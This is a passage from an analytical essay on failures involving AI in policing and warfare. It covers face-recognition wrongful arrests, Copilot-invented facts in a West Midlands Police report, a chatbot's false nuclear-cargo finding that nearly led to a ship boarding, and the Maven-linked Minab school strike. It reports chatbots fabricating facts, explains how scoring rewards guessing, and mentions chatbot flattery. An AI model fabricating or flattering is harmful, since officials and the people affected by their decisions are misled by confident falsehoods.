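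Accuracy may also have improved less on the images police submit than on mugshots. The count of wrongful arrests is incomplete. The Post called the eight it found "probably a small sample", as quoted in Newser's *A Growing Problem* (2025), because most departments do not have to disclose their use of the software. Kimberlee Williams, an Oklahoma grandmother, spent six months in jail after her arrest in 2021 on Maryland warrants, but the ACLU added her case to its list only after thirteen others. Someone on an email list for investigators had run the search and sent her name to a bank, which passed it to the police.

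The yearly count therefore can't show whether the software or the police are getting better, but the case files are more useful. Yu and Wessler attribute at least seven of the arrests to lineups that police built around a search result. In other cases, the only confirmation was an officer's own comparison of two photographs. The files are strong evidence of an institutional cause, though they are a selected sample. An innocent person who has no alibi and closely resembles the suspect might never clear their name, and so would not be on the list.

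### Unequal error rates

Some face recognition algorithms mistake one person for another more often in some demographic groups than in others. A 2019 NIST study quoted in the ACLU's complaint found that false matches were most common among West African, East African and East Asian people and least common among Eastern Europeans, with up to a hundredfold difference between countries. Rank One's algorithms had much higher false match rates for Black people than for white people. The most accurate algorithms in NIST's later tests show very small differences, according to Biometric Update's *Police use FRT in exactly the ways critics fear*. The disparity is therefore largely a limit of the model.

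In December 2025, Britain's National Physical Laboratory published results showing a large racial disparity in the search tool of the Police National Database. At a low threshold, searches for people who were not in the database returned a false candidate 0.04% of the time for white subjects, 4.0% for Asian subjects and 5.5% for Black subjects. For Black women the rate was 9.9%.

The Guardian reported that month that police chiefs had earlier raised the threshold to reduce the disparity, but reversed the decision when forces complained of losing leads. With the higher threshold, the share of searches that returned a possible match had dropped from 56% to 14%. The Home Office said it had bought a new algorithm without significant bias. The disparity came from the model, but returning to the lower threshold after learning of it was an organizational choice.

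Most of the Americans known to have been wrongly arrested after a face recognition match are Black. Unequal error rates may be part of the reason, but so is the choice of whom to search for. In 2020, 111 of the 115 people Detroit police searched for were Black. Even if the algorithm had been equally accurate for all races, three wrongful arrests there would probably all have been of Black people.

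### The case for using it

Michigan's state police argue that without face recognition software, examiners would have to compare images by hand, making investigations slower and more expensive. Detroit's police call it a useful source of leads in violent crimes. But the Detroit department spent about $2.4 million on the technology before 2022 and told BridgeDetroit that it has no figures on how many arrests or convictions resulted.

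In its published figures, London's Metropolitan Police credits live face recognition with 962 arrests in the year to September 2025 and counts ten false alerts among more than three million faces. This is substantial evidence that live recognition is useful, but it is a different task from identifying a suspect from a still image. Live cameras compare passers-by with a limited watchlist, and an officer can question the person on the spot. A detective searching millions of license photographs for a match to a blurry still has neither advantage.

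### Safeguards that do not depend on accuracy

The two Detroit cases show which rules would have prevented an arrest even with the same wrong search result.

| Safeguard | Williams | Woodruff |
|---|---|---|
| A second examiner reviews the lead | No, the reviewer agreed | No, both reviewers agreed |
| Only eyewitnesses view the lineup | Yes | No, the victim was an eyewitness |
| No lineup without independent evidence | Yes | Yes |
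| No warrant based only on a search and a lineup | Yes | Yes |
| Police check the suspect's whereabouts or current appearance first | Yes | Yes |

The list leaves out printed warnings because Williams's report had one and it did not prevent his arrest. ACLU of Maryland notes that police received such warnings in most of the known cases and arrested innocent people anyway. A rule that blocks a warrant when police have no other evidence is stronger, provided that a supervisor who knows the case enforces it. However, some true matches will go unused under such a rule.

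## Invented facts in a police report and a military report

Staff in an English police force and in the US military put false statements from chatbots into official intelligence documents, and the recipients treated the documents as reliable. A chatbot's false sentence reads just like a true one, so it is harder to doubt than a wrong face recognition match, which a detective can check by comparing two photographs.

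### How fabrication arises

Fabrication means that a language model presents a false statement as fact. The model generates its answer piece by piece, with each piece a likely continuation of the text so far. This works well for facts that appear often in its training data. For a rare fact, many continuations look plausible, and the model may produce one that has the right form but is wrong. For example, when asked about a football club's last match in Britain, a model can give an opponent, a competition and a date for a match that never took place.

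Scoring can encourage guessing. Suppose developers give a model one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If its guesses are right 20% of the time, guessing scores 0.2 points on average, while "I don't know" scores 0. If developers instead subtracted a point for each wrong answer, guessing would average 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, and "I don't know" would score higher.

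A model with documents or a search tool has less need to guess, but it can still misread a source, merge two sources or invent details to fill a gap between them. Fabrication usually reflects a limit of the model, because a better model with the same inputs could have answered correctly or reported that it found nothing.

### The match that never took place

Fans of the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv were banned from its match against the Birmingham football club Aston Villa on November 6, 2025. Home Secretary Shabana Mahmood said in a statement in Westminster Brief's *West Midlands Police* that the city council decided on the ban on the advice of its safety advisory group, which acted on a recommendation from West Midlands Police.

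The police had real grounds for concern, because they had intelligence that some local people were calling on others to "arm themselves" before the match. But the Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), a report by members of Parliament, found that the "tipping point" was the force's view of the disorder around Maccabi's match against Ajax in Amsterdam in November 2024.

The force's commanders described that disorder in a letter on October 10 and in a longer written report for the advisory group's meeting on October 24. Cooke (2026), in *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups*, lists eight inaccuracies in the longer report. Sir Andy Cooke was then the chief inspector of constabulary, who inspects police forces in England and Wales. His list includes these:

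| The force's claim | What Cooke found |
|---|---|
| Maccabi's most recent match in Britain was against West Ham on November 9, 2023 | There was no such match |
| The Dutch deployed 5,000 officers | Dutch commanders said 1,200 |
| Maccabi fans threw members of the public into the river | One Maccabi fan ended up in a canal, apparently thrown in by members of a pro-Palestinian group |
| Fans seriously assaulted Muslim taxi drivers | Official Dutch reports mention one assault on one driver |
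| Several Dutch officers suffered injuries | One officer lost some hearing |

Someone from the force told Cooke's inspectors that the West Ham match came from a search with Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, and called it "an AI hallucination". The committee saw confidential evidence that some key claims about Amsterdam also came from Copilot, but its report does not identify them. At least one error was human, since Craig Guildford, then the chief constable, admitted that the figure of 5,000 officers was a "professional assumption". The Dutch commanders told Cooke that they had mentioned 5,000 to the force, but as the number deployed for a different match, in Paris.

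Cooke concluded that confirmation bias had influenced the force's assessment. Police Professional's *‘Confirmation bias’ influenced WMP’s recommendation to ban Maccabi Tel Aviv fans* gives the inspectorate's definition, a tendency to interpret new information as confirming what one already believes. All seven errors about Amsterdam made the disorder or the fans look worse, which fits this explanation. If the errors had been independent and equally likely to go either way, the chance of that would be 1 in 128. The true chance is higher, since the errors were not independent and Cooke chose which to list. A leading question to Copilot could also have produced one-sided answers, but neither official document quotes what the user typed.

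### What the force told Parliament

The force gave three accounts of where the match came from. On December 1, Guildford told the committee that it came from "social media scraping" and denied that anyone had used AI. On January 6, he said the force did not use AI and that the match came from a Google search. Six days later, he wrote to the committee to correct this. He named Copilot as the source and apologized.

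The committee concluded that Guildford had not intentionally misled it, because nobody had told him about Copilot before he gave evidence on January 6. But others in the force knew by then, and the committee criticized his "remarkable lack of professional curiosity". According to a parliamentary statement in Westminster Brief's *Maccabi Tel Aviv Fan Ban*, the force was considering AI at the time but had not yet authorized it. The JC's *West Midlands Police used false information created by AI to justify ban* reports that an ethics panel had questioned weeks earlier whether the force should use AI at all. Staff who use an unauthorized tool have a reason to hide it, which makes errors harder to trace.

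Guildford has since retired. Police Professional reported that he had compiled the AI material himself, which conflicts with both official documents. The Independent Office for Police Conduct (2026) wrote to the committee in August about its investigation of Guildford and other members of the force.

### The checks in Birmingham

The false match passed through several people's hands before anyone caught it.

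| Step | Possible check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Someone in the force searches with Copilot | Get permission to use the tool | Missing |
| Copilot returns the West Ham match | Look it up in published results | Missing |
| The match enters the written report | Send the material through the force's intelligence structure | Incomplete: some material bypassed it, and the commander responsible for intelligence took no part |
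| Senior officers approve the report | Ask for the source of each claim | Missing or ineffective |
| The safety advisory group considers the report | Compare it with public Dutch accounts | Missing, although the chair had asked for "robust" information |
| *The Sunday Times* obtains a document that Cooke believes was the report | Ask the Dutch police about its claims | Worked for the Amsterdam claims, 17 days after the match |
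| Cooke's inspectors interview the force | Ask where the match came from | Worked, and led to Copilot |

The elected police and crime commissioner, who oversees the force, also reviewed its information about Amsterdam. In November he told the committee that the advisory group was responsible for the decision, and he raised no concerns about the evidence.

The force should have discovered the error while planning the match. It wanted to learn from police who had dealt with Maccabi's fans, and the London police were an obvious source of advice if the club had played West Ham there two years earlier. One call to them would have revealed that the match never happened. Cooke found that the force had consulted only the Dutch police about their experience, although Maccabi had played more recently in other countries.

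### Would the ban have happened anyway?

The invented match cannot have caused the original decision, because the advisory group decided on the ban on October 16 and the match first appeared in the report for October 24, when the group was reconsidering. At most, it helped keep the ban in place.

The claims about Amsterdam are harder to rule out. The letter of October 10, six days before the decision, contained some AI material. The police did not repeat the letter's inaccuracies in their oral briefing on October 16, but Cooke points out that the commanders would have had them in mind when they recommended the ban. However, the force already preferred a match without away fans. The chair of the advisory group had asked on October 9 for a clearer rationale for that preference, and the letter was the reply. Unless someone had consulted Copilot earlier, its answers supported a view that the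 force already held.

A model that fabricated less would have kept out the West Ham match and some of the claims about Amsterdam, but it would not have changed the figure of 5,000 officers, the real threats in Birmingham or the force's wish to avoid a repeat of the 2023 disorder by Legia Warsaw fans. The committee also could not rule out political influence, because councillors who had campaigned against the match sat on the advisory group.

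An ordinary source check would have removed more of the errors. The force made its claim about the river after reviewing official Dutch reports that contradicted it. The false document therefore resulted mainly from institutional friction, though a model limit produced part of the content. Confidence in this is high because two official inquiries found the same failure to check. It is much less certain that accurate evidence would have changed the decision.

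### A Chinese ship and a false nuclear finding

In spring 2026, during the US war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the episode for CNN in September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. Their sources are anonymous, and nobody has publicly named the chatbot involved.

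Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) summarizes CNN's account of an analyst at Special Operations Command who entered intelligence about a Chinese ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot. The software combined public information with classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other signals) and wrongly identified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report and sent it out.

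Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) quotes passages of a CNN story that give the number of sources for each detail. Four sources described plans to intercept the ship. Two said that armed personnel were preparing to board, and two said that military planes were in the air, with one source saying both. One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war".

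Shortly before the operation, officials examined the report more closely, discovered the chatbot's error and cancelled the operation. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* adds that the ship continued its voyage. This was a near miss, unlike the strike on a school in Minab.

| Step | Possible check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot identifies the cargo | The analyst rereads the manifest and the intercepts | Missing or ineffective |
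| AI formats the finding as a report | The analyst marks which parts came from AI | Apparently missing, since officials discovered the AI's role later |
| The report circulates | A second person traces the finding to its source | Missing or ineffective |
| Commanders prepare to board | Officials examine the underlying intelligence | Worked, with planes already in the air |

CNN did not report what prompted the last check. If commanders always examine the intelligence before boarding a foreign ship, the safeguard worked as intended, though late, but if one official happened to be suspicious, the military was lucky. CNN's sources also said similar errors had happened before, but uncaught errors may remain unknown, so these reports can't show how often the checks fail.

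### When a finished format stops being evidence

Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, notes that the familiar format apparently made the false finding look like conventional intelligence. Commanders had some reason to trust that format. When people had to write such reports themselves, a complete report meant that a trained person had spent time on it and might well have noticed a weak source.

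Suppose half of the findings that reach a commander have been vetted. If 95% of the vetted findings and 10% of the others arrive in a polished format, a polished finding has about a 90% chance of having been vetted. If AI formatting then raises the share of unvetted findings that look polished from 10% to 90%, that chance falls to 51%, so polish is almost no evidence of vetting. Commanders who learned to trust polished reports before AI formatting will be too confident in them until they notice the change.

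Exact details can mislead in the same way. The false West Ham match included a competition and a date, which a reader would expect only from someone who had looked it up. Rank also played a part in Birmingham, where Cooke criticized the unusual number and seniority of the police at the advisory group's meetings. The committee recognized that the group's members would not have wanted to second-guess a partner organization.

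A more useful sign of vetting would be a link from each important claim to the passage that supports it, plus the name of a person who has read that passage. A model can link to a source that doesn't support the claim, so someone still has to read the source.

### A better model or a source check?

The model's error was a larger cause in the ship case than in the Birmingham case. According to CNN, the false finding was the reason for the whole operation. A model that had identified the cargo correctly, or marked it as unidentified, would probably have prevented the episode.

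A source check before the report went out might also have prevented the error, depending on what kind it was. If nothing in the manifest or the intercepts suggested a nuclear program, anyone who looked for the supporting passage would have found none. If the manifest listed equipment with both civilian and nuclear uses, a hurried reader might have made the same mistake as the chatbot, and the check would have needed a specialist. CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying, so an outsider cannot tell which kind of error this was.

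In its summary, *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (The Straits Times, 2026) blames the analyst for misidentifying the cargo, but the body of the article blames the chatbot. On the evidence so far, the chatbot produced the false finding, and the analyst and the reporting process failed to catch it. Confidence in this account is low because it rests on one news organization's anonymous sources, and neither the Pentagon nor the command that supplied the intelligence answered CNN's questions.

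The choice of tool might also matter if the analyst used a commercial chatbot when a government system was available, but CNN could not establish whether that happened. A former senior official told CNN that the government's internal tools are not necessarily very different from commercial ones.

Schuler reports that American military and intelligence organizations use different AI systems and safety procedures, and have no single standard for verifying the systems' output. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth promised to "eliminate bureaucratic barriers" to military AI. Officials argue that the United States must not fall behind China. That competition is a reason to remove slow approvals for routine work, but tracing one claim to its source takes little time compared with preparing an armed boarding.

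### How often models fabricate

The Maritime Executive describes newer leading models as less likely to invent results but still capable of error. Neither official document on Birmingham gives Copilot's version or error rate, and nobody can look up the military chatbot's error rate because the chatbot is unnamed. We therefore don't know how much the model contributed to either failure.

A general fabrication rate for leading models would be only a rough guide, because summarizing one supplied document is easier than combining a manifest, public websites and intercepts. The unit also matters, since a rate per claim is much lower than a rate per report. Suppose a model fabricates 1% of its claims, independently of each other, and a report contains 50. The chance of at least one fabrication is then 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. If the model fabricates only 0.1% of its claims, the chance falls to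 about 5%, but an organization that produces hundreds of such reports would still circulate false statements regularly unless someone checked them.

### Do rarer errors make checking weaker?

People may check less carefully when they seldom find a mistake, as the operator of Uber's test car did after dozens of uneventful trips. Defense One (2026) describes two related studies. Researchers at Wharton found that people who used language models spent less and less time scrutinizing the results, and relied on the model's judgment even when they knew it was wrong. A Princeton paper found that chatbots' flattery gave users false confidence and reinforced their preconceptions. These findings make weaker checking plausible, but they concern chatbot use and flattery, not the effect of a lower error rate.

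Weaker checking would not necessarily cancel the benefit of a better model. If f is the share of claims that are false and c is the share of false claims that reviewers catch, the share of claims that are false and get through is:

f × (1 − c)

| | False claims from the model | Caught by reviewers | False claims that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model, careful reviewers | 1% | 90% | 0.10% |
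| Better model, reviewers catch half | 0.1% | 50% | 0.05% |
| Better model, nobody checks | 0.1% | 0% | 0.10% |

With these invented figures, the better model would do no harm even if everyone stopped checking. But if reviewers had originally caught 95% of false claims, only 0.05% would have got through, and stopping all checks with the better model would double that. Complacency would therefore do the most harm in an organization with excellent reviewers, while one that barely checks, as West Midlands Police did, would almost certainly gain from a better model.

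These shares leave out how much people use the model and what they use it for. If a better model leads staff to ask ten times as many questions, or to rely on its answers for more dangerous decisions, total harm could rise while the error rate falls. An organization can test its reviewers by planting a few false statements in draft reports, counting how many the reviewers catch, and removing the rest before the reports go out.

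## The strike on the school in Minab and the Maven targeting system

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, a missile hit a girls' elementary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The missile was almost certainly American. A military database still listed the school as part of a naval base, which it had once been. Many people blamed AI because the US military was using a platform called the Maven Smart System to plan and manage its strikes, but the false information came from the database, unlike in the case of the Chinese ship, where it came from a chatbot.

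### From Project Maven to the Maven Smart System

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 because it was collecting far more drone video than its analysts could watch. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* describes the first product, which the team sent to the Middle East that December. The product identified people, vehicles and types of building in the video, with about 80% accuracy after a week of use. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir took over.

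Today's Maven Smart System does much more, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* from CSIS, a Washington research institute. Image recognition models search satellite and drone pictures and draw a yellow box around each possible target. The platform shows these detections on one map together with radar, intercepted signals and documents. In 2024, the system at Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs US operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources.

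When a user selects a target, the software lists the forces that could strike it, ranked by distance, time and fuel, and the user can order the strike from the same screen. A language model summarizes documents, answers questions and looks for patterns in thousands of detections. At the time of the Minab strike, that model was Anthropic's Claude. The Pentagon has since told its vendors to remove Claude after a dispute over the terms of its use, and Anthropic is contesting the order in court.

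Maven's main advantage is speed. In army exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using the system matched a targeting team from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had more than 2,000 staff. In Iran, the system helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, which CSIS calls a tenfold increase over what was possible before. Drew Cukor, Project Maven's founding director, said analysts used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analyzing it. A military could use the time saved to check each target more carefully, strike more targets, or both.

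### How well Maven recognizes objects

In the best-known public test results, from 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for analysts working with the army's 18th Airborne Corps. Its training images came mostly from deserts, and it did worse in other landscapes, a clear case of brittleness. Air Force Times still cited the 60% figure in March 2026, and no newer rate seems to be public. CSIS reports that the platform has improved dramatically since 2024 but gives no recognition rate.

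If the analysts and the software saw the same images, most of the gap between them comes from the model's limits, because the images contained enough information for a person to get the answer right. The 2017 test used different footage and categories, so its 80% result does not show that Maven has become worse.

Matviyuk, a Ukrainian drone developer, told Air Force Times that automatic targeting captures "less than half of the targets" because the rest are camouflaged. Enemies use camouflage to try to create an information limit by removing the needed facts from the image. Better software can help only if some trace of the target remains in the image or another sensor, such as radar, still detects it.

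These figures explain little about Minab because they measure whether software can find an object in an image. The school building was easy to find, but the military was wrong about what it was used for.

### The strike and the number of dead

The school stood less than 100 yards from an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps naval base, according to *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026). Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* reports that three missiles struck the compound in rapid succession while between 170 and 264 pupils were there. An Associated Press investigation could not establish how many of the munitions hit the school itself (*A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago*, 95.5 WSB, 2026).

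The United States has not formally accepted responsibility. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads CENTCOM, told Congress in May that the attack "correlated" with a US strike (Lotz, 2026, *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes*). In June, President Trump said he did not think it was "us". But the weapon was a Tomahawk cruise missile, which only the United States was firing in that war. The New York Times (2026) also reported in March that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible.

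Counts of the dead vary.

| Origin of the count | Dead |
|---|---|
| Minab's prosecutor | 156, including 120 schoolchildren and 26 teachers |
| Independent investigators | 157, including 123 children |
| Iranian state media | 168 or 182, depending on the news report |
| Iranian authorities, speaking to The New York Times in March | At least 175 |

The prosecutor's and investigators' figures come from *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026). Naharnet's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026) gives the state media figure as 168 people, most of them children, while Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* gives it as 168 children and 14 adults. One of these accounts has probably confused the total with the number of children.

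There is still no complete public list of the dead. Human Rights Watch (2026) could immediately match only some of the reported names with body bags and caskets. According to the Associated Press, the Pentagon's silence and the Iranian government's political use of the attack have hindered independent counts. The exact number matters to the families and to any trial, but it doesn't help explain what caused the strike.

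### How a school stayed on the target list

Satellite images from 2013 show the school building inside the naval compound. By 2016 a wall separated the school from the compound, and the school had its own entrance. A playground and sports markings appeared years before the attack, and an image from December 2025 shows dozens of children in the yard.

The newsletter article *27 Years Later, Still Bombing the Wrong Targets* suggests how the building could have become a target without anyone choosing to hit a school. The whole base probably had one database entry, and an old plan for war with Iran probably included the building as one of several points to hit. This explanation is informed guesswork, but it fits the dates.

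According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarizes a Los Angeles Times report, at least one analyst noticed the change and noted it in a digital tool in 2019. The tool had no link to the official target database, so the note never reached commanders. People reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody updated its entry.

That database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule, and Congress's auditors pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020. The Decoder also cites a New York Times finding that the images used for the strike were seven years old. If so, they dated from about 2019, when the wall and separate entrance were already there. The images' age would then be only part of the explanation, because a careful look could have raised doubts.

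Harici's *Senior US military officers ignored system alerts on obsolete targets* (2026) summarizes a CNN report on the last weeks before the war. Analysts had too little time to update thousands of records, so they started with moving targets and places that threatened US forces, and left fixed sites for later. This order made sense given the worry that targets would move away, but it did not match the order of attack, since the military struck the Minab site on the first day.

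Both databases showed warnings that old entries needed checking, and a target needed a senior officer's approval to go on the strike list. According to Cohen's sources, senior commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency". It would help to know how many entries carried the same warning. If most of the Iranian targets did, commanders could have learned little about the school from the warning on its entry, and they may have become used to overriding it, as nurses do with false alarms.

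US doctrine also lets commanders request target vetting, an optional separate review of whether the underlying intelligence is accurate. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable, but nobody has said publicly whether it took place. Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon adviser on targeting, told The Intercept (2026) that relying on outdated imagery was common but that an initial image should be "just the start" of the work.

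The Pentagon had also cut the staff who might have asked such questions. The Intercept's *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence shrank from 40 people in January 2025 to nine by the end of that year. CENTCOM's own team went from ten people to one. These cuts cannot explain the false entry, which was years older, and it is uncertain whether a full team would have reviewed this site. One defense official told The Intercept that the Pentagon's leaders would have sidelined even a fully staffed center.

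### What speed does to errors

Faster targeting can increase the number of mistaken strikes because it adds targets and leaves reviewers less time to check each one. Suppose 1% of target records are seriously wrong and reviewers catch 90% of those. With 100 targets, the expected number of mistaken strikes is 0.1. With 1,000 targets, it is 1 if the reviews are equally good and 10 if nobody has time to review the records. These error rates are invented, but the example shows why a tenfold increase in targets can lead to far more than ten times as many mistakes.

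Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace says in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) that operators have very little time to review the intelligence on each target, and that mistakes will follow. Commanders would answer that surprise matters most on the first day. That is a good reason to hurry strikes on mobile missile launchers, but not on buildings, which stay in place while someone checks their records.

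### Who blames what

Five accounts explain the strike, and their sources had access to different evidence.

| Account | Main explanation | Basis | What it could not show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semafor, March 2026 | Analysts missed the school or failed to record it | Former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign | What reviewers did with this target |
| Los Angeles Times | Databases that did not share information | Findings of the investigators, as reported to the newspaper | Whether anyone ordered target vetting |
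| CNN, July 2026 | Commanders bypassed warnings | Three sources familiar with the decision | How the commanders themselves explain it |
| Bloomberg, September 2026 | Old data, a wrong classification, short deadlines and heavy reliance on AI | Officials familiar with the unreleased Pentagon inquiry | How much weight the inquiry gives to each cause |
| UN fact-finding mission, September 2026 | The United States did not do enough to verify the target | Evidence available outside the US government | Anything in US targeting records |

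*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), published by Semafor, goes furthest in clearing the technology of blame. Its sources said AI would probably not have made this error, because comparing satellite images or searching the internet could have revealed the school. The school even appeared in Iranian business listings. The New York Times had reported a week earlier that officials thought new technology was an unlikely cause.

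These accounts came out before the Pentagon's investigator submitted a report in April. Much of what Albergotti's sources described was normal practice, such as how long reviewers usually have. According to the article, nobody knew whether reviewers had asked for a computer comparison of the images. The sources were well placed to explain how a false record arises, but not how much the people approving this strike relied on Maven.

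The September account comes from officials who knew the inquiry's findings. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) summarizes Bloomberg's report. The September account contradicts the March accounts less than it seems to. People created the false record and failed to correct it, while reliance on AI may explain why nobody questioned it on the day of the strike.

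But "heavy reliance on AI" could describe several different problems. Reviewers might have assumed that any target displayed in Maven was already verified (automation bias). Maven might have enabled a pace that left no time for review. Or the Pentagon might have spent money on AI that it should have spent on its databases. Better training would address the first problem, a slower schedule would address the second, and a different budget would address the third.

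There is also less independent evidence than the number of accounts suggests. The Decoder mentions that Bloomberg had contacted the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which runs the target databases, so the Los Angeles Times story may have been Bloomberg's own reporting. Some accounts may also rely on the same anonymous officials, and some officials may want to protect a command, an agency or a contractor.

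The UN mission had the least access to American information. It wrote to the US government three times and received no answer. It found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack, and that it had failed to do "everything feasible to verify" the target. The mission also rejected the idea that a missile aimed at the base had gone astray (Anzalone, 2026, *UN Report*).

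This finding is compatible with a false record, because the attacking force could have aimed at the building without knowing it was a school. The mission's legal conclusion also does not depend on whether a person or a program made the mistake, because the attacking force has the duty to verify. The legal scholars Woodcock and Dorsey (2026), in *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law*, similarly consider it too narrow to ask only whether AI misidentified the school.

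### Changing the software or the record

Nobody can run a substitution test on the strike, but the reporting is detailed enough to think through what would probably have happened with different software or a different record.

| | Old record | Corrected record |
|---|---|---|
| No Maven | Strike still plausible, perhaps later | Almost certainly no strike |
| Maven as it was | The strike took place | Almost certainly no strike |
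| Maven with added checks | Depends on whether commanders act on a warning | Almost certainly no strike |

The false record would have existed without Maven. Human Rights Watch cites a report that CENTCOM officers created the strike coordinates from outdated DIA data, which does not require AI. *27 Years Later, Still Bombing the Wrong Targets* concludes that Maven may have helped make the rush possible but was not to blame for this mistake. Militaries have also made terrible errors without AI. In 1988, the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people, and investigators blamed overwhelmed personnel.

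A slower campaign might have spared the school. If the United States had been able to hit only a tenth as many targets on the first day, it might have struck the base later, after analysts had updated its entry. But a naval base on that coast could easily have been on a shorter list too, and the entry had already been wrong for about ten years.

Reports also conflict about what Maven did. The Decoder reports that Claude, running inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* places the school on an "AI-generated target list" but calls AI's role in the strike unclear. Albergotti's sources describe a list people had compiled over decades and say the language models mostly scanned and summarized documents. Both accounts could be true if Maven drew its suggestions from the old list. In that case, the software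 repeated a human error but may also have made the target look newly confirmed.

The strike would almost certainly not have happened if the record had correctly identified the target as a school, even with Maven unchanged. Military experts told Albergotti that a target identified as a school would have been removed from the list. Their account is the best evidence that the record mattered more than the software.

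The table's last row concerns the claim that AI could have caught the error. Software that compared each entry with recent images and public listings would probably have flagged the school. But the databases had already flagged the entry as old, and commanders went ahead. A specific message that children were playing in the yard would have been much harder to ignore than a general warning about old data, so better software might have helped, but it could not have guaranteed that the strike would be called off.

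The main cause was therefore institutional friction, since nobody corrected the outdated record and commanders overrode warnings. Confidence in this is fairly high because all the detailed accounts include the outdated record, even if they share some sources. If Maven had no current data on the site, the missing fact was an information limit. If it had recent images but did not compare them with the record, that was a limit of the system as built. Confidence about how much Maven contributed is low because no public document shows what the reviewers saw or how long they had.

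### More AI as part of the remedy

CENTCOM responded partly by using more AI. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting, describes dozens of changes that CENTCOM, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made to the platform. The platform can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. CENTCOM also added more publicly available information and strengthened its procedures for reviewing planned targets.

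These changes suggest that software checks against such an error were feasible, though they do not prove that Maven caused it, because an organization can use software to guard against a human mistake. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, "so they don't get them". If he is right, the lack of such checks was at least as much a procurement failure as a technical limit.

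The changes also don't fix the source of the error, because Maven cannot correct the official database. Unless an analyst who sees a flag changes the record, the same false entry may return in the next plan. Extra checks could make reviewers more trusting if they assume that a target without a flag is safe.

The civilian protection center has also developed an AI assistant, which reportedly cut the time needed to produce civilian assessments by 97% in an army exercise. At that rate, nine people with the assistant could produce more assessments than 40 without it. But the figure doesn't measure accuracy, and a faster assessment helps only if it reaches the commander before the strike.

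### Data, judgment and an objection

The strike fits a general argument about military AI that the economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay make in *Prediction and Judgment* (2022). In their account, AI makes prediction easier, which raises the value of what prediction depends on, which is good data and human judgment about what matters. They expect AI to work well in tasks with reliable data and clear aims, such as some logistics, and to struggle in much of combat, where enemies hide and deceive and commanders must weigh conflicting goals.

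In Minab, the data were wrong, and overriding the warnings was a judgment about whether speed was worth the risk. More accurate image recognition would not have corrected the data or changed that judgment. Their argument also explains why Maven could save so much labor and still leave the military dependent on a few people who maintain records. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had become a neglected career field and that by 2017 he could barely find people for it.

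The need for human data work may shrink more than Goldfarb and Lindsay's argument suggests, because AI could improve the data it depends on. A system that reads public listings and compares images every week could find thousands of outdated records that no human staff would have time to check. CENTCOM's remedy relies on AI being able to do this, and language models have become much better at such work.

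But finding an inconsistency does not show which record is right. An enemy can put a playground on a base or a command post in a school, and an analyst then needs other evidence. Someone also has to decide how much doubt should stop a strike. AI could considerably reduce the number of outdated records without taking over that decision, so the objection weakens the argument's claims about data more than its claims about judgment.

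### What publishing the inquiry would settle

An officer from outside CENTCOM led the inquiry and submitted a first version of the report in April, according to members of Congress. By late November the Pentagon had not released it. A US official told Cohen that the report was delayed for further examination because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps. About two dozen Democratic senators have demanded an unclassified account.

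After a notable strike, analysts almost always review all the relevant imagery and intelligence, but by early July the military had not ordered that review. Cohen's sources call this unprecedented. The official replied that the inquiry was meant to replace the review and that the two could not take place at the same time.

A published report with supporting records could answer several factual questions:

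- Did the building enter the strike list through Maven, through an older war plan or through both?
- What did Maven show about the site, and did it have access to recent images?
- Who overrode the warnings, and how many other targets carried them?
- Did anyone order target vetting or a comparison of images?
- How long did reviewers spend on this target?

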